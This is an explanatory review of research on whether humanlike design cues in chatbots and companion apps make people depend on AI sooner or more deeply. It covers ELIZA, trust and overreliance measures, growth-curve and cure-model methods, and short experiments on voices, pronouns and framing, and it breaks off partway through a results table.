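# Humanlike AI design and how fast people come to depend on AI

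## Humanlike design and dependence on AI: the basic terms

Developers often build artificial intelligence (AI) systems to resemble people. A chatbot, a program that converses in ordinary language, may have a first name and a warm voice, write "I'm sorry to hear that", and ask how yesterday's job interview went. Companion apps such as Replika, which offer an artificial friend or partner, are built around such features, and general-purpose assistants have many of them too. Researchers call these features anthropomorphic or humanlike cues. They can make software more pleasant to use, but critics fear that they also make people depend on AI for answers or company. To test whether they do, researchers have to distinguish a system's design from the user's reaction to it, and define "depend".

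### What designers add

*All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024) lists nineteen features that may lead people to see an AI system as human. Most of them, along with a few from other work, fall into four groups.

| Kind of cue | What it includes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Voice and appearance | realistic speech, a face, an avatar (a figure on the screen that stands for the system), fluid movement in a robot | the customisable avatars on Replika |
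| Self-reference | a human name, "I" and "my", claims to a human identity | the name Alexa |
| Emotional language | stated feelings, sympathy, wishes | "I'm sad to hear you're not doing well" |
| Relationship-building | follow-up questions, self-disclosure, memory of earlier talks, declarations of friendship | "You're my best friend" |

The groups overlap. Another of the paper's examples, "I feel lonely when you're not around", belongs to the last three, so an experimenter who tries to vary only one kind of cue will often vary others too.

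Suppose a user named Tom asks an AI how long to boil an egg so that the yolk stays soft. An AI with few humanlike cues might reply, "Six minutes from the boil for a large egg. Cool in cold water." One with many cues, speaking aloud under the name Maya, might answer, "Morning, Tom! I love a runny yolk. I'd give a large egg six minutes from the boil, then cold water. Is it for your daughter again? I was worried when you told me she'd stopped eating breakfast. Let me know how it goes!" Both replies give the same cooking advice, but the second adds a name, a voice, the word "I", a professed taste and worry, a detail from an earlier conversation, and two openings for another message.

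Companies add some humanlike cues deliberately, such as a name, a voice or the "typing" icon used in messaging apps. Other cues come from training, so a product may end up humanlike even if its developer didn't intend it. Language models, the programs behind current chatbots, learn to predict the next word in text that people wrote, including text about their feelings and childhoods. Akbulut and colleagues cite an analysis of common sources of training dialogue in which a fifth of the dialogues mentioned behaviour that would sound anthropomorphic coming from a machine, such as crying at a film. Later training meant to make a model helpful can add more of these cues.

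Humanlike cues are part of the product, while anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities to something that is not human, happens in the user. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 works on the ethics of humanlike chatbots and found broad agreement on that definition, but much less on how to put it into practice. One user may feel that a bare text box understands her, while another may find a chuckling synthetic voice gimmicky. The distinction affects what a study can prove. Researchers can learn what the cues do by randomly assigning people to a high-cue or low-cue version. If they instead ask users how human a system seems, and the heaviest users answer "very", the heavy use may have come before that impression.

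### Why people respond

The oldest case is ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. As Weizenbaum (1966) explained in *ELIZA*, the program did little more than scan a typed sentence for a keyword, match the sentence against a template, and rearrange the pieces. For example, it could match "It seems that you hate me" to the template "any words, *you*, any words, *me*", keep the word between "you" and "me", and insert it in a stock phrase to produce "What makes you think I hate you". If it found no keyword, it printed an empty remark or returned to something said earlier.

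The best-known set of rules imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum chose that role because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. A patient who mentions a boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum argued that the speaker supplies this assumption, along with the sense of being understood. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024), he intended the program as a platform for studying how people interpret and misinterpret a conversation with a machine, and did not set out to invent the chatbot.

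Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months, asked to try the program. After a few sentences, she asked him to leave the room. David Berry compares Weizenbaum's 1967 and 1976 accounts in the Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024). In the later account, Weizenbaum concluded that even very short contact with a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking" in normal people. Later writers called the habit of reading understanding into a computer's words the "ELIZA effect".

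Weizenbaum's conclusion is partly about speed, and the anecdote is weak evidence for it. One person wanted privacy, perhaps because she felt understood or because she did not want her employer to read her conversation. Neither explanation establishes whether she came back the next day. ELIZA did have humanlike cues. It had a woman's name, and in the printed sample conversation it used "I" and said it was "sorry to hear" that the user was depressed.

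In the 1990s Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University tested this kind of observation in experiments. In the best known, from 1994, students took a lesson from a desktop computer, which then praised its own teaching. Some rated the lesson on that same computer and others on an identical one in another room. Those who used the same computer gave higher marks, even though it had no voice or pictures and never used the word "I". People are similarly kinder about someone's work when that person asks for their opinion. Nass and Moon (2000) reviewed a series of such studies in *Machines and Mindlessness* and concluded that people apply social rules and expectations to computers mindlessly. Researchers call this idea "computers are social actors". On this view, a person can be polite to a machine while knowing what it is. If that is right, reminding users that they are talking to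 software may do little to stop the social response.

The original experiment had ten people in each group. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated it with 132 people and found no politeness. She suggests that people respond socially to new technology and that the response fades as the technology becomes ordinary, though she allows that people today may have assumed the two computers were connected, and so been polite to both. Chatbots may still be new enough to prompt the response. In *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, the researchers expect the older finding to hold for language models because these are still emerging and give richer social signals than a desktop computer could, but this is only an expectation so far. Nass's group had held that time and experience make no difference to the response. If Heyselaar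 is right, some of what people feel towards a chatbot in the first week will fade without any change in its design.

Some people confide in a program, while others only type commands into it. ELIZA and the politeness experiment don't explain this difference. *On seeing human* (2007), by the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo, proposes three causes.

- **Available human knowledge.** People know more about people than about anything else, so they draw on that knowledge when they meet something unfamiliar, and more readily if it has a face or a voice.
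- **The wish to predict.** Treating a thing as if it had a mind gives people a way to anticipate it. Epley's example, in Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, is a car. When it starts, the driver thinks nothing of it; when it does not, the driver gets angry at it. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, found more anthropomorphism when an object behaved unpredictably, and also when they paid people to predict it correctly.
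- **The wish for company.** Lonelier people were more likely to see human traits in Clocky, an alarm clock that rolls away from its owner.

Nass's group used "anthropomorphism" to mean a conscious belief that a machine has human characteristics. Waytz, Epley and colleagues use it more loosely, for anything from a passing metaphor to real conviction. The looser sense suits chatbots better, because many users would deny that the program has feelings but still hesitate to be rude to it.

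Humanlike cues work mainly by bringing to mind what users know about people. A user's wish to predict the system depends partly on how erratic it is, and the wish for company depends on the rest of the user's life. The three causes may also change differently over time. Waytz and colleagues note that children anthropomorphise animals less as they learn more about them, and a familiar machine is usually more predictable, so the first two causes ought to weaken with use, though loneliness need not. However, a chatbot that words its answers differently every day may stay unpredictable for longer than a car.

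### Trust, reliance, overreliance and emotional dependence

Trust is an attitude: the expectation that a system will help when the outcome is uncertain. Researchers usually measure it with questionnaires. Reliance is behaviour, and means acting on an AI's output or turning to it for help. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), a paper on AI systems that explain their output, describes a common laboratory measure known as weight of advice. A participant makes an estimate, sees the AI's estimate, and gives a final one:

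weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Someone who values a house at 300,000, sees the AI's estimate of 400,000 and settles on 350,000 has given the AI's advice a weight of one half. A weight of zero means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of one means they adopted it completely.

Giving a high weight to AI advice is not a mistake if the advice is good. Overreliance means accepting an output that is wrong, so researchers have to know which outputs are wrong to measure it. Suppose an AI reads ten scans and gets two wrong. A doctor who accepts all ten readings is right eight times out of ten, but she has overrelied in both cases where she could have. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that separate cases where the AI is right from cases where it is wrong. It excludes studies that measured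 only accuracy, agreement with the AI, or changes of mind, because those measures can't be used to distinguish sensible reliance from blind reliance. The review also records the opposite error, underreliance, which is rejecting correct advice.

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) extends the term "overreliance" to include giving AI a task one should have done oneself. It distinguishes these single misjudgements from overdependence, a lasting habit of letting the system do one's thinking, and notes that either can occur without the other. It adds that overreliance is much harder to detect when somebody asks a chatbot whether to leave a marriage, because that question, unlike the reading of a scan, has no correct answer to check against.

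Emotional dependence is the need for an AI's comfort or company. Researchers mostly measure it by asking users. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, asked about attachment and about three signs from addiction research: salience (the activity dominates a person's thoughts and behaviour), tolerance (the person needs more and more of the activity to get the same effect) and withdrawal (unpleasant feelings when the activity stops or suddenly decreases). Behaviour can also indicate emotional dependence. Akbulut and colleagues describe owners of voice assistants who felt close to the device and were reluctant to exchange it for an equally capable one, which suggests they needed more than its function.

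Reliance, trust, overreliance and emotional dependence do not have to occur together. An accountant's firm might require her to use an AI tool that she thinks is poor. She relies on it all day without trusting it, and would be relieved to lose it. As long as she catches its mistakes, she does not overrely on it. Her retired father talks to a companion app every evening and is miserable when the service is down, yet he would never take its advice about his pills or his savings. He is emotionally dependent on the app, but testing whether he accepts wrong answers would not show overreliance. A survey of trust might give the two similar scores. "Dependence", without an adjective, covers both lasting reliance and emotional dependence, and a finding about one is weak evidence about the other.

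### From cues to dependence

Akbulut and colleagues describe how humanlike design might lead to harm. They think seeing a system as humanlike is unlikely to do harm by itself, and that the harm comes through trust and emotional attachment. They consider trust reasonable when it is based on a system's real ability, but object to developers encouraging trust based on a feeling of closeness. They identify five more immediate risks of trust and attachment. Users may give away private information, or let the system, or whoever controls it, steer their decisions. They may follow bad advice on matters such as health or money. They may feel betrayed when an artificial friend produces nonsense. And some may come to feel responsible for its supposed well-being, and check on it compulsively at the expense of their own lives. In the longer term, people across whole societies might withdraw from one another,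 lose interest in beliefs they do not share, or end up with company that does not satisfy them, though Akbulut and colleagues call these longer-term risks hypothetical.

Ferrario and colleagues link different kinds of dependence to different qualities that users attribute to a chatbot. Users who see it as an expert may rely too much on its advice, while those who see it as caring may become emotionally dependent and put off seeking help from people. The paper also reports counterarguments, including that a humanlike manner can bring relief and make people more open to care. Only six of the 22 works it reviews report empirical studies, so most of these links are still hypotheses.

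Neither map covers timing in much detail. Suppose a company gives its chatbot a name, a voice and a memory, and a month later more users than before say they would be upset to lose it. The new design may have sped up an attachment that the same people would have formed later anyway, drawn in people who would otherwise never have become attached, or deepened the attachment of those who already were. The results of a single survey after one month would look much the same in all three cases, so they would do little to show whether humanlike design changes when dependence forms, whether it forms, or how deep it goes.

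## How to tell faster dependence from greater dependence

A survey taken a month after a redesign catches each user at one point on a path. To say what the redesign did, researchers need some idea of the path's shape. The simplest shape that rises and then levels off is

D(t) = S + (C − S)(1 − e^(−kt))

Here D(t) is a user's dependence after t weeks, on a scale from 0 to 100. S is her starting level, measured at first contact, and C is her ceiling, the level she settles at if she keeps using the product. The rate, k, sets how quickly her dependence approaches the ceiling. With k = 0.5 it covers about 39% of the remaining distance each week, and with k = 1 about 63%. The formula can describe reliance or emotional dependence, though the same user may have different values of S, C and k for each.

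A humanlike cue could affect any of these quantities. A warm voice might raise the starting level by making a strong first impression. Small talk might raise the rate by leading a user to confide in the first week instead of the third. A chatbot that presents itself as a friend might raise the ceiling by giving her a reason to come back that a plain one never would. The speed-only claim is that humanlike design raises the rate, k, but not the ceiling, C, so people reach the same level of dependence they would have reached anyway, but sooner.

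Psychologists have used the same curve for habits. Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2010), in *How are habits formed*, asked 96 volunteers to repeat a healthy behaviour, such as eating fruit with lunch, every day for 84 days and to rate how automatic it had become. The curve generally fitted better than a straight line, but it fitted well for only 39 of the 82 people who supplied enough data. It may fit dependence on AI no better, so the formula is more useful for working out what a study could detect than for predicting what will happen to a particular user.

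### One early score, several explanations

Suppose a company tests three versions of a chatbot on users who all start with no dependence on it. Version A is plain, while B and C add different humanlike cues.

| Design | Ceiling | Rate per week | Dependence after 1 week | Dependence after 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.5 | 23.6 | 51.9 |
| B | 60 | 1.0 | 37.9 | 58.9 |
| C | 96.3 | 0.5 | 37.9 | 83.3 |

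After one week, B and C look identical, and both look worse than A. But B's users have already covered most of the distance to their ceiling, and A's users will soon catch up with them, while C's users have covered well under half of the distance to theirs. By the fourth week, the gap between A and B has shrunk from 14 points to 7, and the gap between A and C has grown to 31. One early measurement is therefore not enough to tell whether a design makes people dependent faster or makes them more dependent in the end.

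The word "faster" is also confusing because dependence can gain more points a week without having a higher rate. At the outset, it grows by k(C − S) points a week, which is 30 for A, 60 for B and 48 for C. Design C gains points more quickly than A at the same rate because its users have further to go. A steeper slope under humanlike design could therefore reflect a higher rate, a higher ceiling or both. This applies to any straight-line slope, including those that *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports over 20 sessions for AI that does or doesn't try to build a bond with the user.

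Researchers in neighbouring fields have run into the same difficulty. Lally and colleagues point out that a single measurement of habit strength does not show what stage of habit formation a person has reached. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) make a similar criticism of research on trust in automation, most of which relies on one questionnaire at the end of an experiment. Two people can give the same answer while one's trust is rising and the other's is falling.

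Their own experiment also shows where a smooth curve may mislead. Seventy-five people did 40 rounds of a picture-recognition task with an automated adviser and rated their trust in it after every round. Wrong advice lowered trust by more than right advice raised it, so reliance on an AI that makes visible mistakes may rise in small steps and fall in large ones. Emotional dependence has no such obvious check, because comfort isn't right or wrong the way a recommendation is.

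### Whether dependence forms at all

An average dependence score of 30 could mean that every user scores 30, or that half score 60 and the rest score zero. The growth curve describes people who become dependent to some degree. Many users may never reach a level that counts as dependence, however long they use the product, and a humanlike cue might change how many do.

Let p be the share of users who can become dependent on a given design, and let h be the weekly hazard, roughly the chance that such a user who is not yet dependent becomes so in a given week. If the hazard stays constant, the share dependent by week t is

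p(1 − e^(−ht))

If 300 of 1,000 users would eventually become dependent (p = 0.3), a weekly hazard of 0.05 among those 300 produces 54 dependent users after four weeks and 278 after a year. A hazard of 0.10 produces 99 and 298. Doubling the hazard nearly doubles the early count but barely changes the later one, as the speed-only claim predicts. A design with the lower hazard and p = 0.545 would also produce 99 dependent users after four weeks, but about 505 after a year.

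Statisticians call this a mixture cure model, because they developed it for diseases from which some patients recover for good. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, write it in terms of the people who have not yet had the event, such as a relapse:

share without the event at time t = (1 − p) + p × U(t)

U(t) is the share of susceptible people who have not yet become dependent by time t. With a constant hazard h, U(t) is e^(−ht), and subtracting the whole expression from 1 gives the formula above. In medicine, the model helps distinguish treatments that cure more patients from those that only postpone relapse, which is the aim of *A multiple imputation approach to distinguish curative from life-prolonging effects* (2024). For chatbots, a "cured" person would be one who will never become dependent.

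As *A 2-step estimation procedure for semiparametric mixture cure models* (2022) explains, a mixture cure model lets one variable affect the share of people who ever experience an event and another affect when they experience it. A researcher could include the humanlike cue in both parts of the model and compare its two effects. If the cue only speeds up dependence, it should affect the timing but not the share. The model can't identify which individuals are susceptible, though, because if a user isn't dependent after four weeks, a researcher can't tell from the data whether that user will never become dependent or will just take longer.

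The method therefore needs follow-up that lasts until nearly all susceptible people have had the event. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe a check that divides the share of susceptible people who are still event-free at the end of the study by the share of all participants who are, and treats a ratio below 0.05 as a sign that the study ran long enough. In the example, the ratio for the slower design (h = 0.05) is 0.87 after four weeks and still 0.10 after a year. It takes about 67 weeks to fall below 0.05, while the ratio for the faster design does so in about half that time. If humanlike cues do speed up dependence, a trial must run long enough for the plain version to meet this threshold.

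Ending a study early can make its estimates too high or too low. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues cite an analysis of six cancer trials, each examined at two follow-up times, in which early estimates of average survival sometimes differed meaningfully from later ones, in no predictable direction.

Similar shares of users can become dependent on two addictive drugs at very different speeds. In *Probability and predictors of transition from first use to dependence* (2011), Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues used a large American survey to estimate how many users of each drug ever become dependent on it. They estimated 20.9% for cocaine and 22.7% for alcohol, but half of the cocaine cases had appeared about 4 years after first use, and half of the alcohol cases only after about 13. Ten years after first use, the estimates for nicotine and cocaine were also close, at 15.6% and 14.8% (quoted by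 Drug Policy Facts). Over a lifetime, however, the estimate for nicotine rises to 67.5%, more than three times the figure for cocaine, so a ten-year study would have missed most of the difference. Users of these drugs also differ in many other ways, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the drug.

### What can hide the difference

A late first survey can make the design that creates dependence sooner appear to create it more slowly. Design B's users complete 95% of their growth in dependence in three weeks. If researchers first survey users after two weeks and again after six, they record a rise of 8 points for B and 19 for A, because most of B's growth came before the first survey. Participants may also have used similar AI before the study. Hwang and colleagues, for example, introduced an unfamiliar bot to people who already had AI companions. Someone who chats with Replika every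 night is unlikely to start at zero with a new chatbot.

**A trial shorter than the growth period** can fail to distinguish a faster rate from a higher ceiling. Early on, the curve is almost straight, and its slope depends only on the rate multiplied by the distance to the ceiling. Suppose one design has a ceiling of 50 and a rate of 0.1, and another has a ceiling of 91 and a rate of 0.05. Their scores never differ by more than half a point in the first four weeks, but after a year they are about 50 and 84.

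Lally and colleagues saw the effect in volunteers who had not levelled off within 84 days. The fitted curve often gave them an implausibly high ceiling, in a few cases far above the top of the scale. Among the 39 people whom the curve fitted well, the median time to reach 95% of the ceiling was 66 days, with a range from 18 to 254. The longest times are projections beyond the end of the study. *The Shape of Habits*, a plan for repeating the work at several centres, also stresses how small the sample was. If dependence on AI grew at the median rate, a four-week trial would capture about 69% of the growth, compared with about 24% at the slowest rate.

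*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) suggests that short studies may miss a rise in dependence. It followed up participants in a five-week experiment on social and emotional use of AI, which had found no measurable increase. Among the 114 people who answered again a year later, average dependence on a scale from 5 to 20 had gone from 6.01 before the experiment to 6.33 just after it and 6.87 at follow-up. The rise is small, and because AI systems changed a great deal in that year, the study could not separate a change in the users from a change in the products. The rise also doesn't show that the experiment had a lasting effect, because participants who had received AI tasks and those who had not did not differ significantly at follow-up.

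**Ceiling and floor effects.** If a questionnaire's maximum score were 60, Design C's users would reach it after two weeks and stay there. At week four, researchers would record 60 for C and 58.9 for B, and might conclude that both designs had made people dependent faster but not more dependent. In simulations, *Analysis of change in patient-reported outcome measures with floor and ceiling effects* found that a maximum score shrinks the measured gains of people who start near it, and that the usual adjustments for starting scores do not remove this bias. A minimum score can also hide differences. In Suh and colleagues' sample, about half the participants gave the lowest possible answers on using AI to escape their problems, so the scale could not separate those who rarely did so from those who never did.

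Interest in a new technology often falls as it becomes familiar, which researchers call a novelty effect. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026) summarises research on large displays and virtual-reality classrooms that found the effect was strongest just after a system arrived or changed. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a study by Croes and Antheunis in which people had seven short conversations with a chatbot over three weeks. Over that time, they liked the chatbot less and told it less about themselves.

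Novelty could produce Design B's first-week score without any change in rate or ceiling. Suppose a cheerful voice adds 14.3 points to Design A's score in the first week, and this bonus halves every week. Users would score 37.9 after one week and 53.7 after four, by which time they would be less than two points above users of the plain version. But a falling score doesn't necessarily mean that novelty has worn off. *Robot-Initiated Social Control of Sedentary Behavior* (2025) found that fewer people stood up at a robot's prompt in the second session than in the first, and suggested that participants might also have felt less need to be polite.

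**Dropout** can raise a group's average score even if nobody changes. If half of 100 users score 20 and half score 60, the average is 40. If 25 of the low scorers stop answering, it rises to about 47. The problem is worse when one design loses more people than another, as a dull chatbot might. In Suh and colleagues' follow-up, dropout probably lowered the average instead. The 35 people who did not return were younger and more impulsive than those who stayed, and 74% of them had reported a mental-health condition, against 47% of those who stayed. The researchers consider the remaining sample to be at lower risk than the original.

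### A trial that could separate rate from ceiling

A study must first randomly assign people to a chatbot with many humanlike cues or one with few, since lonely people might otherwise choose the warmer version. Both versions should run on the same model, with equal ability and equal access, and the developer should update them together.

Researchers have to measure dependence before the first conversation and at every session for the first few weeks, when a difference in rate is easiest to see. After that they can measure less often, but they should continue until scores in both groups have been flat for some time. Given the habit data and the cure-model example, that could take a year or more. They also have to use the same measures throughout. Suh and colleagues measured problematic use only in the final survey and changed their frequency-of-use scale between surveys, so they could not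 trace the growth of either.

Behavioural outcomes matter because humanlike cues may lead people to rate a chatbot more kindly in a questionnaire, as Nass's students did with their computer. To measure overreliance, a researcher could plant occasional wrong answers and record how often users accept them. For emotional dependence, she could record whether users return without a reminder and what they do during a planned outage. Time spent is a poorer guide, since a chattier program takes longer to use. In Suh and colleagues' data, problematic use correlated more strongly with using AI to manage feelings (0.69) than with how often people used it (0.44).

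Participants who stop using the chatbot should stay in the study, because stopping is a result and differs from refusing to answer a survey. The analysis should estimate each person's starting level of dependence, how fast it grows and where it levels off. It should also estimate the share of participants who ever cross a threshold for dependence that the researchers set in advance.

A recent trial on snacking comes close to this plan, although it concerned how a habit ends. In *Habit degradation strategies promote faster early reductions in unhealthy snacking habit strength*, Edgren, Baretta and Inauen (2026) randomly assigned 313 people to a technique for breaking the habit or to a control group, and asked them to rate the habit's strength daily for 12 weeks. On a scale from 0 to 4, the habit weakened by 0.07 points a day in the first week among people using a technique and by 0.03 in the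 control group. By the end, average strength was 1.49 in the technique group and 1.72 in the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

That is roughly what a speed-only result would look like, but the trial also shows how hard such a result is to establish. Edgren and colleagues had enough participants to detect a final difference of half a point, so they could have missed a smaller one. They could identify a plateau for only 66 people, too few to compare reliably when the groups levelled off. Participants supplied just 52% of the scheduled ratings, and about a third of the plans they wrote did not match their assigned technique. To show that ceilings are equal, rather than just fail to find a difference, a chatbot trial would need a larger sample and better compliance.

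### When the cue or the AI goes away

Another test is to remove the humanlike cue. Suppose users of Designs B and C have reached their ceilings, and the company then switches them all to the plain Design A. If the cue only affected speed, B's users should stay at 60, which is also Design A's ceiling. C's users should fall gradually from 96 towards 60, reaching about 65 after four weeks if they moved at Design A's rate.

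A lasting fall in dependence after users switch from the humanlike version to the plain one would count against the claim that humanlike design only speeds up dependence. A brief dip might only reflect annoyance at losing a familiar voice. No fall is harder to interpret. The humanlike cue may never have raised the level of dependence users eventually reach, or it may have created an attachment that lasts after the cue is removed. Comparing the switched users with people who had the plain version from the start would help to distinguish these two explanations.

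Removing the AI altogether tests something different. Reliance in the narrow sense stops at once, because there is nothing left to consult. Researchers can instead track how long users miss the system, whether they can do the work unaided, and whether they go back when it returns. Dependence may decline fastest at the start. In the snacking trial, habit strength fell about twice as fast in the first week as in the second, and the people who reached a plateau took 22 days on average, with a range from 1 to 79. Recovery from drug dependence takes far longer. *Addiction and Choice* reports that a roughly constant proportion of dependent users quit each year, which produces the same kind of exponential curve running downwards. Neither timescale necessarily applies to chatbots.

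When users can recover, faster dependence can also increase the number who are dependent at any one time. If 5% of the dependent users among the 300 susceptible recover each week and can later relapse at the original hazard, the number dependent settles at 150 with a hazard of 0.05 and at 200 with a hazard of 0.10. The cue therefore raises the number dependent by a third without making anyone newly susceptible.

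Even if people never recover, faster onset adds to the time they spend dependent. In the cure-model example, doubling the hazard cuts the average wait before dependence from 20 weeks to 10. The extra ten weeks of dependence may matter little to someone who enjoys a companion app, but they could be harmful for a reviewer who comes to rely on an AI before learning where it makes mistakes.

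## Experiments lasting one session

The simplest way to test a humanlike cue is to give it to a random half of the participants, let everyone use the system once, and compare the two groups right afterward. Such an experiment measures something close to the starting level of the growth curve. Dependence has little time to form in half an hour, so researchers mostly measure trust, agreement with the AI's answers, or how much people write to it.

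### A voice and the word "I"

In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) tested two cues, a spoken voice and the word "I", on 2,165 people in the United States aged 18 to 90. Each participant clicked through 20 ready-made questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking, such as what temperature chicken needs to reach, and got a ready-made answer to each. Half of the participants only read the answers, and half also heard a synthetic female voice read them aloud. Within each half, the answers began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found" and were otherwise identical.

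The voice made the system seem more humanlike, but by less than one point on a scale that went up to 25. It also made people rate the answers as more accurate, although the words were the same. It had no overall effect on how trustworthy they found the system, how risky they thought it would be to rely on a wrong answer, or whether they would check the answers elsewhere.

The pronoun "I" had less effect than the voice. It didn't change how humanlike the system seemed, and its effect on the other ratings depended on the topic. With "I", people rated answers about medication as more accurate and less risky to rely on, but answers about careers as less accurate and riskier. The paper's abstract includes only the medication result. Cohn and colleagues speculate that "I" made an answer sound like an expert's when it was full of doses and side effects, and like a personal opinion when it was about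 changing jobs. They also point out that "I" appeared only in a repeated opening phrase, which people may have learned to skip, while the voice lasted for the whole answer. A chatbot that used phrases like "I think" in every paragraph would be a stronger test.

Ratings of humanlikeness and trustworthiness were strongly correlated, but neither the voice nor the pronoun raised the trustworthiness ratings. The correlation may arise because some people give everything high ratings. The voice's effect on how humanlike the system seemed may also have been too small to affect trust.

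### Open conversation in ten countries

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) let people talk freely, in their own language, with OpenAI's GPT-4o, whereas Cohn's participants could not ask their own questions. The two studies in the paper had 3,500 participants in total, all of whom knew they were talking to an AI.

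In the first study, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with a chatbot for four or five minutes about everyday subjects such as food. Afterwards, 68% rated it as somewhat or completely humanlike, and 75% rated it highly for being conscious. But when the researchers asked an open question about what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. About 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% how well it understood their point of view, and 23% the speed of its replies. A rating scale that includes the word "conscious" may therefore prompt a judgement that users would not otherwise have made.

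The researchers used these answers to design the second study, in which they varied two groups of cues independently. The study had 2,400 participants, 400 in each of Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States.

- **Design.** The humanlike version had a local first name (Alex in English) and a human emoji, wrote informally, and varied the speed and length of its replies. The plain version had a robot emoji and replied quickly, evenly and neutrally.
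- **Sociability.** The humanlike version was warm and empathetic, asked social follow-up questions, and adapted to the user's style. The plain version kept to facts and the task.

On a five-point scale, the design cues alone raised ratings of humanlikeness by 0.204, and sociability alone raised them by 0.181. The two together raised ratings by 0.386, almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. But the most humanlike chatbot did not seem more intelligent or competent than the plainest one.

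Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used a trust game to measure trust through behaviour. In the usual version, a player receives some money and decides how much to pass to a partner. The experimenter multiplies that amount, often by three, and the partner decides how much to give back. A player who passes on 60 of her 100 points might get back 90 of the resulting 180 and finish with 130, or get back nothing and finish with 40. Passing on a large amount makes sense only if she expects the partner to be fair. In this experiment the partner was the chatbot, and participants could entrust it with 0 to 100 points, with a real reward at stake.

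People entrusted practically the same amount to the most and least humanlike chatbots, with a difference of 0.002 standard deviations (d = 0.002). Equivalence tests ruled out a difference of 0.2 standard deviations or more, a common threshold for a small effect. People also didn't report more trust overall in the most humanlike chatbot.

Participants wrote more to the humanlike chatbot (d = 0.25). The paper's main text describes this measure as the number of messages, but the graph's caption describes it as their average length. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 60% of the humanlike group scored above the plain group's average. The humanlike chatbot also wrote more, although nobody had instructed it to, so people may just have replied to longer messages at greater length.

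These results are evidence against the idea that humanlike cues raise trust in general after a short, everyday chat. They are much weaker evidence about overreliance, because the game tests whether people expect a partner to share fairly. Someone could expect fair sharing and still doubt what the chatbot says about a drug. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to medical advice, financial guidance or emotional support in a crisis. Writing more to a chatbot isn't the same as depending on it, though longer conversations may give a bond more chance to form.

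The averages also hid differences between countries. In Brazil, humanlike cues made people write more, see the AI more as a friend, report more trust in it, and say they were more likely to use AI again. In Japan, the version with humanlike design but no added sociability lowered reported trust, the sense of friendship and the intention to use AI again. The researchers suggest that people familiar with humanlike machines may expect more of them and notice sooner when something feels fake.

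The country results are exploratory, with only about 100 people per version in each country. They also cover 108 comparisons (six outcomes, three humanlike versions and six countries), and about five would look significant by chance even if the cues did nothing. The contrast between Brazil and Japan is a good reason to repeat the experiment there, but it doesn't yet justify designing different chatbots for the two countries.

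### Describing AI as a companion or a machine

A company can make an AI seem more humanlike just by describing it differently. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, using videos less than five minutes long. In their first study, 470 American adults either watched a video that presented language models as machines, as tools or as companions, or watched no video. They then rated how far language models possess each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things.

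The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. But it did not make people trust the models' output more. Trust averaged 4.31 after the companion video and 4.77 after the tool video. People may expect kindness from a companion and correct answers from a tool, in which case advertising an AI as a friend could make its factual claims less persuasive.

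Changing only the wording has even less effect. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), Inie, Druga and colleagues wrote two short pitches for each of 16 invented products, one with humanlike language, such as a system that "knows" or "decides", and one without. Across two studies, 954 people compared pairs of products, one with each kind of pitch, and chose the one they would trust more. When asked about their own use, they chose the product with the humanlike pitch 51% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split.

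The type of product seemed to matter more. For personal assistants, people preferred the humanlike pitches in both studies, even though the second study used a different kind of humanlike language. For drones, they preferred the plain pitches in the first study but not in the second.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had participants read seven or eight pages of articles that described language models or recommendation systems in either humanlike or plain terms. Before and after reading, participants answered questions such as who is to blame when an AI causes harm and whether people might lose control of AI. On 12 of 13 measures, the evidence favoured no difference between the two versions, and on the other it was inconclusive.

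A separate group read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Their view of AI's effect on society became much more negative, so the method could detect a change of opinion. All 815 participants answered immediately after reading, and Hou and colleagues note that small effects might build up over years of headlines. Neither they nor Inie and colleagues had participants use a system, so their results concern first impressions of a description, not the effect of daily use of a chatbot that talks about its feelings.

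### Accepting wrong answers

Ratings of trust and accuracy do not measure overreliance, so Chen and colleagues deliberately included wrong AI answers in a second study, with 604 people. After watching the same videos, or none, participants answered eight hard questions with two options each, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to travel from the mouth to the stomach. A fictional AI called Theta gave them an answer to each question. Half of its answers were wrong, and half of both the right and the wrong answers contradicted themselves.

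| Video | Agreement with Theta's answers |
|---|---|
| Companion | 76.6% |
| None | 75.8% |
| Machine | 75.1% |
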